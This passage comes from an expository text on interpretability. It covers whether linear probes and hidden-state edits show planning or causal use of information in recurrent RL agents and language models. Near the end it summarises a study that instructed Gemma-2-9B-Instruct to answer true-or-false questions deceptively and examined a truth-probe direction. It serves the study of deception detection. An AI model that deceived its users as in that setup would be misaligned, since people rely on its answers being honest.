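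The maze probe would behave the same way. Its false alarms occur in lit corridors before left turns, and a second probe trained on those cases would learn to detect left turns and still score 90%.

Some of what the second probes learned may still be relevant, since a picture that fools a horse probe may well show a cow, which has many of the same features. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, the standard probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Pasted backgrounds look odd and may disturb the network in other ways, but probes trained to mark where the object is in the picture fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Choosing between the two kinds of probe by their accuracy on the original pictures would therefore favor the standard probes, which depend more on the background.

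A probe can lose much of its accuracy when a correlation is broken and still detect more than that correlation. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four language models for three yes-or-no properties of a user's request, such as whether it needs outside information. They kept all variants of a scenario in the same split, much as one keeps all the steps of an episode together. The probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of ordinary requests, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for classifiers that saw only the text. The researchers then wrote requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the number the user wants. The probes fell to between 58.2% and 62.3%, so they had relied heavily on wording. But the text-only classifiers fell to between 35.9% and 38.6%, and the probes' lead over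 the best of them grew from 7–9 points to 20–24.

The most useful test cases for memory are histories that contain the same events in a different order. In a 2026 experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B processed about 4,000 invented logs of login sessions. The events determined which of six states a session was in, such as "logged in" or "locked", but the state names never appeared in the logs. A linear probe identified the state 88.6% of the time. A tally of the events is often enough to work out the state, so the probe was also scored separately on cases where the same tally can lead to different states. On those cases, no method that ignores order can exceed 60.4%, and the probe scored 80.8%.

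The 20-point margin rules out a tally as the whole explanation, but the probe could still be using order in a simpler way. A login followed by a logout leaves the user logged out, and the reverse leaves the user logged in, so a probe that read only the most recent login, logout or failed attempt would get many of these cases right. If $z$ is that most recent event, the same formula gives a ceiling for this shortcut. A probe would also have to beat that ceiling before its score counted as evidence that the model tracks the whole sequence.

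## Does decoding an agent's future show that it plans?

Researchers train probes to predict what an agent will do ten or fifty steps later. Such a probe can often succeed even when the agent computes nothing beyond its next step, so its success doesn't by itself show that the agent has a plan, although some researchers take it as evidence of one.

Take an agent that follows arrows painted on the floor of a maze. Its position now settles where it will be in 20 steps, so a probe that reads the position can predict the turn it will make there. More generally, if the environment turns state $s$ and action $a$ into the next state $T(s, a)$, and the agent chooses its action by a fixed policy $\pi$, each state follows from the last by $F(s) = T(s, \pi(s))$, and

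$$a_{t+k} = \pi\bigl(F^k(s_t)\bigr),$$

where $F^k$ means applying $F$ $k$ times. Any hidden state that identifies the current state therefore contains full information about every later action, whether or not the agent plans. Randomness in the policy or the world makes the forecast worse but doesn't change the argument.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A successful probe is at most evidence that the agent has formed such a sequence.

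### Forecasts from OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a team of LSTM agents that played Dota 2, a game of about 40 minutes in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small neural networks on the LSTM's hidden state to predict events such as the destruction of a tower. The label for an event $T$ steps away was $\gamma^T$, with $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$. At about 7.5 steps per second, an event one minute away has a label of 0.61, and the label rises towards 1 as the event approaches. Training used 34-second slices of the game, so the decoders' own predictions at the end of each slice were used in place of labels for later events.

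Decoders for later versions of the agent scored better and gave earlier correct warnings, and Raiman and colleagues concluded that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. However, they compared the decoders only across versions of the agent. They reported no score for the same decoders on the agent's inputs, which could be enough to predict an attack when, for example, several characters are walking towards a tower. They also did not change the hidden state to see whether the agent's objectives changed with it.

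The decoders also predicted events that could hardly be the agent's plans, such as the enemy destroying the team's buildings or a character dying. In one case, the predicted risk of death rose sharply and the character narrowly escaped. Forecasts of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000, while forecasts of the team's own objectives peaked around version 10,000. These results fit an agent that has learned to judge a situation well, which it needs to do to estimate its future reward. The agent may also have had plans, but the decoding results can't distinguish planning from good judgment of the situation.

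### Where a foraging agent will be

The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* use a 512-unit GRU for memory and search a 96 × 96 grid for food and water while avoiding predators. Linear decoders could use an agent's hidden state to predict its position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The paper presents this result as support for long-range memory and planning.

The decoders had to beat a baseline computed from how far the agent moves on average. This baseline is easy to beat because it ignores where the agent is now. An agent five squares from the eastern edge can move at most five squares east but about 90 west, so its current position gives a lot of information about where it will go and where it came from. A regression on the current position alone would have been the right comparison.

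The researchers had trained the network to output the agent's current position, using an extra loss alongside the reward, so the hidden state held that position. When they removed this loss, decoding of past and future positions fell to chance. The agents did worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns changed little. So the information about future positions seems to have come mostly from training the network to track the current one, and the structured foraging didn't depend on it.

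### Do planners' inner states predict more?

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a better baseline. They trained four kinds of agent on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Two, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by simulating moves in a learned model of the game. The third, DRC, is a recurrent network that has no such model but behaves as if it plans. The fourth, IMPALA, had no memory in this experiment and served as the non-planning agent.

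For each agent, a neural network was trained to predict the next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. One version of the predictor received the current state and action, and another also received the agent's inner state. For MuZero, the inner state was the sequence of moves its search had visited most, and adding it raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Accuracy fell short of 100% because MuZero searches again at every step and may then choose different moves.

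For DRC and IMPALA, the hidden activations helped only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may just be an easier form of the current state to learn from. The second explanation is a serious possibility for DRC because IMPALA, which supposedly has no plans, also gained.

They also ran the DRC and IMPALA agents forward inside an accurate learned model of the game and gave the predictor the result. Its predictions were even more accurate than those based on the explicit planners' plans. IMPALA's next five actions were therefore almost fully predictable from the present, as the formula above implies, although the agent had not computed them in advance.

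### Sokoban, square by square

DRC is the best-studied case of planning in a recurrent agent. In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 area. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, and nothing in the game is random.

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is laid out like the board, with a small vector for each square. It updates each vector from that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Bush and colleagues' agent has three such layers, each with 32 numbers per square, and it runs all three layers three times before every move. Each of these runs is called a "tick".

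This layout lets a researcher probe one square at a time. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the cell state to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five classes, the four directions and "never". The smallest probes took only the 32 numbers at the square itself as input and had 160 weights. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on data from 1,000 episodes on other levels.

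Because most squares are "never" squares, Bush and colleagues scored the probes by *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the five classes. If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always answered "never" would score only 0.19.

The probes on the cell state scored far higher than the same probes on the observation. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input improved the observation probes a lot but the cell-state probes hardly at all. The agent's memory at a square therefore contains information about that square's future that is not visible in the square or next to it.

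The comparison shows that the agent has gathered the relevant information and stored it at the right square in a form that a linear probe can read, which the arrow-following agent would not need to do for squares far ahead. It doesn't show that the agent has a plan, because the baseline gets at most nine squares as input, while the memory at one square has received information from much of the board. A stronger baseline would process the whole board with a convolutional network.

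### A plan that changes while the board stays the same

When the probe's predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop. In one level, the arrows at first show a box going down a corridor to the nearest target, which would block the corridor and leave the agent unable to finish. Over the next few ticks, the arrows change to a longer route that works.

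They also forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 of the decoded routes rose over those ticks. Since the board didn't change, a probe that depended only on the current observation would have made the same predictions throughout. The improvement therefore came from changes in the network's hidden state, which became more predictive of what the agent would eventually do.

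The improvement could still have a cause other than planning. Each update passes information mainly between neighbouring squares, so any computation that depends on distant parts of the board needs several ticks to settle, whether or not it compares routes. The corridor route also counts as a probe error, because the labels record what the agent went on to do. Interpreting it as a plan the agent considered and rejected requires some evidence that these arrows influence the agent's behaviour.

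### Rewriting the route

Bush and colleagues tested this by changing the agent's memory. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To make it take the long route, they added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

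| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. In layer 3, their success rate for the agent's route had a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets of vectors, so at least one set must have succeeded more than 60% of the time. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to stop the agent from taking it. The layer 3 result for boxes is the cleanest, because the probe's vectors usually produced the long route and random vectors almost never did.

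The researchers also marked only the first move of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest itself. In their examples, the remaining moves then appeared in the decoded arrows. A change at one square thus altered the predictions for other squares, as one would expect if the arrows belong to a plan.

Bush and colleagues also compared versions of their agents saved during the first 50 million steps of training, and found that the agents benefited from extra thinking time only once the probes had become accurate. This is weaker support, because many things improve together as an agent trains.

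### Forecasts that don't steer

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and used difficult standard levels in place of hand-built ones. They call a plan "causally represented" if it is both decodable and used by the agent, which they tested by editing the hidden state. To push a probe's score $w \cdot h$ for some direction up to a chosen level $\alpha$, they made the smallest change to the hidden state that would do it:

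$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - w \cdot h)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

They trained several probes and measured how often each could steer the agent.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Steering success, average | Steering success, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
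| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The "best case" column counts a success if any of the alternatives worked. For boxes, the alternatives are three other directions that wouldn't get the box stuck. The box probe found at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened, and it could also steer the agent. The next-box probe also predicted the future fairly well, and its F1 of 74% alone would have looked like good evidence of a plan, but changing what it read had almost no effect on behaviour.

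Bush and colleagues' vectors changed the agent's route more than 90% of the time, which seems to contradict the agent-direction result, but the two tests were very different. Bush and colleagues edited many squares at every step, in levels with a ready alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, in levels where most alternatives are bad, and left the rest of the plan in place, which contradicted the edit. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

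Early in a level, the agent often walks in a small loop without touching a box, although every step costs reward. Forcing it to compute for six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early loops. The agent seems to loop to gain computation time, and the decoded plans do improve faster during loops than at comparable moments elsewhere.

However, a probe for the *value* of each plan failed, so Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value.

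### From probes to path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same network's weights and found that the plan could be read without a probe. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is the grid of values that one of those numbers takes across the board. In some channels, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box there in a particular direction, such as down. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, they labelled 59 as "path channels", which hold the future moves of boxes, the agent, or both.

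Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the moves after that. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the later push is represented in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then in a short-term one.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the 37 other channels and by 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of the path channels, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

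The weights between channels show how the network forms the plan. For example, if a box is on square 1 of a row and a target is on square 6, the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. The network first activates the "push right" channel at the box and next to the target. One set of weights then copies the activation a square to the right, and another copies it a square to the left.

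| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | → | | | | → |
| 1 | → | → | | → | → |
| 2 | → | → | → | → | → |

This picture is simplified, but the real network's weights have this form. Taufeeque and colleagues call them *plan extension kernels*. They encode the fact that a box pushed right in the game ends up one square to the right. Weaker kernels connect different directions, so a route turns mainly when it can't go straight.

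Walls produce negative activation, which the same kernels carry back along the route, erasing it and letting another route grow. To check this, the researchers made the negative values positive, and in a test level the network then drew a route straight through a wall. When two routes compete for the same box, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

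The probe showed that a square's future was decodable, and the interventions showed that the agent used at least some of that information. The mechanism shows where the information comes from. In the maze with painted arrows, the future is decodable because the present determines it. In DRC, the network uses a learned rule for what a push does to fill in squares the agent hasn't reached, and it discards routes that run into obstacles. This process is much closer to planning than anything the probe's accuracy alone could establish.

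It also led to a prediction that no one could have made from a probe score alone. On boards larger than those used in training, the activation fades before a route is complete. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 made the activation last longer, and the agent could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It had previously failed on those larger than 15 × 15.

It is less clear whether DRC *evaluates* its plans. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. When the longer route was three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. It normally chooses short routes because they take fewer updates to complete, and it doesn't seem to compare their lengths. It also rejects impossible routes, which is a kind of evaluation, but a much more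 limited one than working out the reward for each option. Taufeeque and colleagues still count DRC as a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. This classification depends on accepting the strength of a route's activation as a rough measure of its value.

They also argue that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because probes give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their scores support this better for the agent's moves than for box pushes. For moves, editing the channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier linear probe. For box pushes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, so the linear probe had already found most of what mattered.

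Four more DRC networks trained from different random starts developed similar channels and kernels. The account is still incomplete, since it doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another. DRC's memory has a place for every square of the board, which made it obvious what to probe. OpenAI Five's LSTM has no such layout, so a plan there could be much harder to find.

### Later edits by coding agents

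The same question arises for language models, which are not recurrent agents in the sense used here. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained linear probes on two models as they fixed bugs in real software. The probes predicted whether the program would pass its tests a given number of steps later. For one model, the AUC for the current program was about 0.77 on one set of tasks and 0.82 on another. It fell to 0.55 and 0.65 for 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 by 50 steps. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents anticipate programs they haven't written yet.

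Silva and colleagues' labels allow a simpler explanation than planning. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had 52 steps but only two edits, so many forecasts "25 steps ahead" are about a program that already exists. The levelling off also suggests that the probes read something constant, such as the task's difficulty, since an agent facing a task that is too hard for it will probably fail at every step. The shuffled-label control, with an AUC of 0.50, can't rule out either explanation. A stricter test would use only cases where an edit changes the outcome between the forecast and the step it predicts, and would compare the probe with one that gets the current label and the task description. Silva and colleagues point out that they haven't shown the agents use this information.

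In some language models, probes can decode a future output from activations that have almost no influence on it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui had models from three families complete rhyming couplets. Linear probes at the end of the first line could predict the coming rhyme in all three families. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at that point, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme accordingly. The other models took the rhyme from the earlier rhyming word, which was still in the text.

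## Does the agent use what the probe reads?

A hidden state can contain information that no later part of the network uses. For example, Ma and Rui decoded rhymes at a point where most of their models didn't rely on them. Some of this unused information is a by-product of the input, because a recurrent network mixes its observations into its memory, and training removes an irrelevant detail only if keeping it reduces reward. Some is left over from earlier processing. Once an agent has used the colour of a key to choose a door, it no longer needs the colour, but the colour may stay in the hidden state for many more steps.

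### Networks that never needed the property

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTMs, not agents, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network tell the answers apart. They trained a comparison network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They repeated this setup for subject number and object number (singular or plural).

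They then froze the networks and trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the property from sentences in which it varied. The words that indicate the property differed between the probe's training and test sets, so the probe couldn't score well by memorising them.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
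| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Tense, with word vectors learned from scratch | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. The probe did about as well on networks whose task didn't require the property as on those that might have used it. The last row shows that much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors, but some remained without them.

In a simpler test, networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though the task didn't require it. Smaller hidden states made the "c" harder to detect without hurting performance on the main task, so an agent with little spare memory may store less information it doesn't use.

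We can't tell from the comparison networks' probe scores whether those networks ignored tense. The design would also make a good baseline for agents, stricter than an untrained network. To interpret a probe for locked doors, one could train a second agent in houses without locked doors, then probe both agents in houses that have them.

### Ways to edit a hidden state

The direct test is to change the information and watch the agent's behaviour.

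| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a change in behaviour suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a unit | Sets the unit to zero or to its average | The agent depends on something in that unit |
| Erasing a direction | Removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's weights | The agent depends on that weighted sum |
| Adding a direction | Adds a multiple of the probe's weights | That weighted sum can steer the agent |
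| Swapping activations | Copies all or part of the hidden state from another run | The copied part carries what makes the two runs differ |

The iSEE study removed units, Bush and colleagues added directions to a Sokoban agent's hidden state, and Conrad and colleagues swapped whole hidden states. Allchin instead changed the task and the training, which tests what an agent can learn rather than what a trained agent uses.

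Erasing a direction is a projection. If $w$ holds the probe's weights,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The earlier probe for "the mug is visible" has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and constant $-1$. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt 5$, so $\hat w$ is about $(0.894, -0.447)$. For the hidden state $h = (0.9, 0.5)$, $h \cdot \hat w$ is 0.581, so the edit subtracts $(0.52, -0.26)$ and leaves $h' = (0.38, 0.76)$. The probe's weighted sum is now 2 × 0.38 − 0.76 = 0. The edit makes this sum 0 for every hidden state.

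Setting the weighted sum to zero leaves only the constant of −1, so the probe gives "visible" a probability of 0.27 at every step. This is closer to setting the mug to "not visible" than to removing information about it. Replacing $h \cdot \hat w$ with $(h - \mu) \cdot \hat w$, where $\mu$ is the average hidden state, fixes the weighted sum at its average instead.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied erasure to the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe did clearly better than always guessing the majority class. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

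A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Erasing this information from BERT's last layer changed its word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%, so BERT was not using the information there to predict words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. Consistent with this, when they hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing phrase boundaries hurt prediction most in the middle layers, although the effect was small.

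Erasing information about parts of speech did far more damage. Across the six properties tested, though, probe accuracy had no clear relation to the damage from erasure (p = 0.87). With so few properties, the test could have detected only a very strong relation.

Any large edit can hurt a network, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave BERT the true labels of the erased property and retrained its output layer. If performance recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

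The random control turned out to be essential. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared the original method with mean projection. For each class, mean projection erases one direction, which is the average of that class minus the average of all the others. BERT's accuracy without any edit was 94.1%.

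| Erased property | Original method | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, the original method applied more than 760 projections to vectors of 768 numbers, so little of each vector can have remained. Removing random directions did even more damage. Mean projection needed to remove only 41 and 45 directions. Its results support the conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the damage is much smaller than the original results suggested.

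Another method, LEACE, provably removes all linear information about a property. It did less damage than mean projection on all three, leaving accuracies of 86.8%, 71.0% and 90.2%. Some of the damage from mean projection therefore probably came from altering other information in the hidden state.

### When the information survives the erasure

To test whether a network needs the information a probe finds, researchers often erase only the direction the probe reads. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this test doesn't work. Suppose two hidden units hold the same value, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first. Erasing its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second unit. Performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first unit, but doesn't change if it reads the second. The hidden state still contains $y$ in both cases, so neither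 result shows what the network would do without it.

If two units held copies of the same information, a probe with a penalty on large weights would rely on both equally, and erasing its direction would remove both copies. Jiang's probes had this penalty, but the information usually survived erasure in real networks. In 58 of 60 trained networks, a new probe fitted after the erasure came within 0.02 of the original score. The networks were transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and two versions of Mamba, a recurrent state-space model, each with four layers of 128 units. They tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd (parity), how deeply brackets were nested, or the result of a series of permutations.

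Erasing one direction nevertheless lowered the networks' accuracy on brackets by close to a third. It lowered accuracy on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%, although an appendix also lists drops of 19% and 32% for parity. Jiang then kept erasing directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been erased. The last four columns of the table below give the share of above-chance task accuracy that the network lost.

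| Task and network | New probe after full erasure | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | All erased directions | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 66% | 52% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 51% | 37% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| Parity, GRU | 65% | 60% | 0% | 78% | 2% |
| Brackets, transformer | 31% | 83% | 4% | 93% | 59% |
| Brackets, Mamba | 45% | 56% | 3% | 70% | 31% |
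| Brackets, GRU | 38% | 73% | 14% | 90% | 64% |

Jiang concludes that the networks depend on what the probes read. The bracket results are good evidence for this when 32 directions are removed, since removing 32 random directions does little harm. They are weaker evidence when 100 of the 128 directions are removed, because removing almost any 100 is destructive.

The parity results are less informative than they look. Parity usually became readable only in the last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the output layer. The output layer predicts the same label as the probe and, like a linear probe, normally uses weighted sums. If no linear probe can read parity in the last layer, the output layer will mostly fail too, so a large drop in accuracy is nearly guaranteed.

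Some erasures were also far from complete. In the LSTMs trained on parity, a new probe still scored 86% after 100 directions were erased, yet the networks had lost 97% of their above-chance accuracy. By Jiang's argument, that drop shows that the networks depended on a particular form of the information. In one Mamba network, by contrast, erasing 23 directions brought a new probe down to 51% without reducing the network's accuracy. The network may not have been using parity, or parity may have survived in a nonlinear form that this method doesn't remove.

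The layer where a probe is most accurate can be a poor place to intervene. In a larger, pre-trained Mamba fine-tuned on brackets, probe accuracy peaked at 99.0% in the last of 24 layers. Erasing the probe's direction there lowered the model's score by 0.7 points, while the same edit four layers earlier lowered it by 46 points.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. For Sudoku and mazes, erasing probe directions had about as little effect as erasing random ones, while interventions on a whole state had much larger effects. The networks may still have used the information the probe read, unless a new probe trained after the erasure also fails to decode it.

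A null result also needs evidence that the edit can work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) planned such a check for a language model. Steering along a probe's gradient at the point where the model gives its answer should have changed some answers, but it changed none of 400, so the study drew no conclusion from its steering experiments. In an exploratory follow-up, replacing the full activation with one from another run made the model's next mention of an answer match that run 70% of the time, but almost never changed the final answer.

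### Collateral damage and impossible states

A concept's direction often overlaps with those of other concepts, so changing one can change the others. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured this in BERT with separate probes, trained on data in which the target property and a second property were independent. They scored edits from 0 to 1 on how fully they changed the target property, and on the same scale for how well they preserved the second.

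Canby and colleagues compared erasing whether a subject was singular or plural with setting it to the opposite value, using the same linear classifiers for both edits. In the last layer, erasure scored 0.33 for changing the target property and 0.78 for preserving the other property, while setting the opposite value scored 1.00 and 0.72. They suggest that erasure does badly because no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Likewise, a mug is always either visible to an agent's camera or out of sight, so erasing that information may put the agent in a state it has never been in.

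Swapping values between real runs seems safer, but swapping only one direction can also produce an unfamiliar state. To copy the value along a unit vector $v$ from run A to run B, one computes

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can create an effect that doesn't reflect how the network normally works. Suppose unit 1 is 1 when the mug is visible and −1 when it isn't, but no later layer reads unit 1. Unit 2 is always 0, but the policy would respond if it changed. Copying the component along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ from $h_A = (1, 0)$ into $h_B = (-1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$. Unit 2 is now active, so the agent may head for a mug it can't see, even though the network doesn't normally use unit 1's information about the mug.

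A probe with a penalty on large weights would give no weight to unit 2, because that unit never changes. The danger is greater for directions chosen by their effect on behaviour, and for probes without a penalty, which can give a constant unit any weight without increasing their loss. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that unpenalised probes favour features that behave wrongly under intervention. Its first test case is a small process with three hidden states, in which the belief state and the correct prediction for any belief can be calculated exactly. The result of editing the belief can therefore be compared with the correct prediction, which is a stricter test than checking whether behaviour changes at all. The same test would be possible for agents in small simulated worlds.

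When no exact answer exists, researchers can test whether an edit harms only the behaviour that needs the concept. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) erased a direction separating text from images in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both. Accuracy on navigation problems written in words fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. In a comparison with random directions that removed as much of the activation, the gap between the two tasks was 15.2 points for the real direction and −1.9 for the random ones. Matching the amount removed matters because activations may hardly vary along a random direction of unit length, which makes erasing it harmless.

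In two other models, Zhang and colleagues could decode spatial information from the pathway for understanding images, but removing it damaged many abilities at once, so it is unclear whether the models use the information for spatial reasoning.

### Edits in a recurrent network

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) gave one of the first demonstrations that probe directions can control behaviour. In *Under the Hood*, they studied an LSTM language model that had to choose between verb forms such as "suggests" and "suggest". In the difficult sentences, several words separate the subject from the verb, often including a noun that differs from the subject in number.

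The researchers trained linear diagnostic classifiers to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's hidden and cell states. When the LSTM got the verb's number wrong, the number information in those states was often already wrong just after the subject. They therefore paused the LSTM there, calculated each classifier's prediction error, and moved the states a small step along the gradient to reduce it before continuing with the rest of the sentence.

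Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, a gain of only three sentences out of 41, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar, a gain of 18 out of 369. The researchers supplied the correct answer, so the result is evidence about causation, not a practical way to improve the model. Still, an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to improve agreement, and the probabilities of other words hardly changed in the example they give.

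The effect of the edit persisted as the LSTM read on, and in some components it grew. Such delayed effects make interventions on recurrent agents harder to interpret. If a researcher adds 0.5 to a GRU unit whose update gate is 0.9, only 0.05 carries over directly to the next step. The new observation can also restore the old value, since the agent will probably register a mug again if it is still in view. An edit may therefore have no effect because it was too brief.

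Repeating the edit at every step makes the changes build up. With a gate of 0.1, adding 0.5 each time would push the unit towards 5, although GRU units normally stay between −1 and 1. Setting the unit, or a probe's score, to a fixed level avoids this.

A small edit can also grow by itself. Suppose Jaeger's single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2 has settled at 0.96. It returns to 0.96 if an edit moves it to 0.1, but if the edit moves it to −0.1, it reaches −0.94 within five steps and stays negative. Two edits of nearly the same size can therefore leave the unit at values with opposite signs. In an agent, the changed actions also lead to new observations, so researchers should measure the first action after the edit as well as the final outcome.

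A direction found at one time step can also fail at later ones. Giulianelli and colleagues found that classifiers trained at a sentence's subject did poorly on later steps, while those trained between subject and verb worked across several steps. An agent may likewise store a target's position in one form when it first sees the target and in another while walking towards it. Researchers should therefore refit the probe a few steps after the edit to see whether the information has come back. Jiang erased directions from the vectors passed between layers, which left each GRU's own memory intact. To remove information from an agent's memory, the same test would have to edit the vector that the agent carries from one time step to the next.

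### What a truth probe weights and what drives the answer

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the probe's largest weights may point to the wrong parts of the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model received factual statements and was told to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A linear truth direction in its activations separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

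They decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. This one had 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the truth probe, and separately by how much a small change in each affected the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small part of each list.

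They then removed features 16 at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped. They also measured how much the probe's output changed relative to its original value.

| Removed features | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest contributions to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
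| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's output three times as much as the features high on both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. A feature can align well with the probe and still matter little because it is rarely active. The best set came from a learned selection that considered both alignment and activity, and it shared only three features with the 16 most aligned ones.

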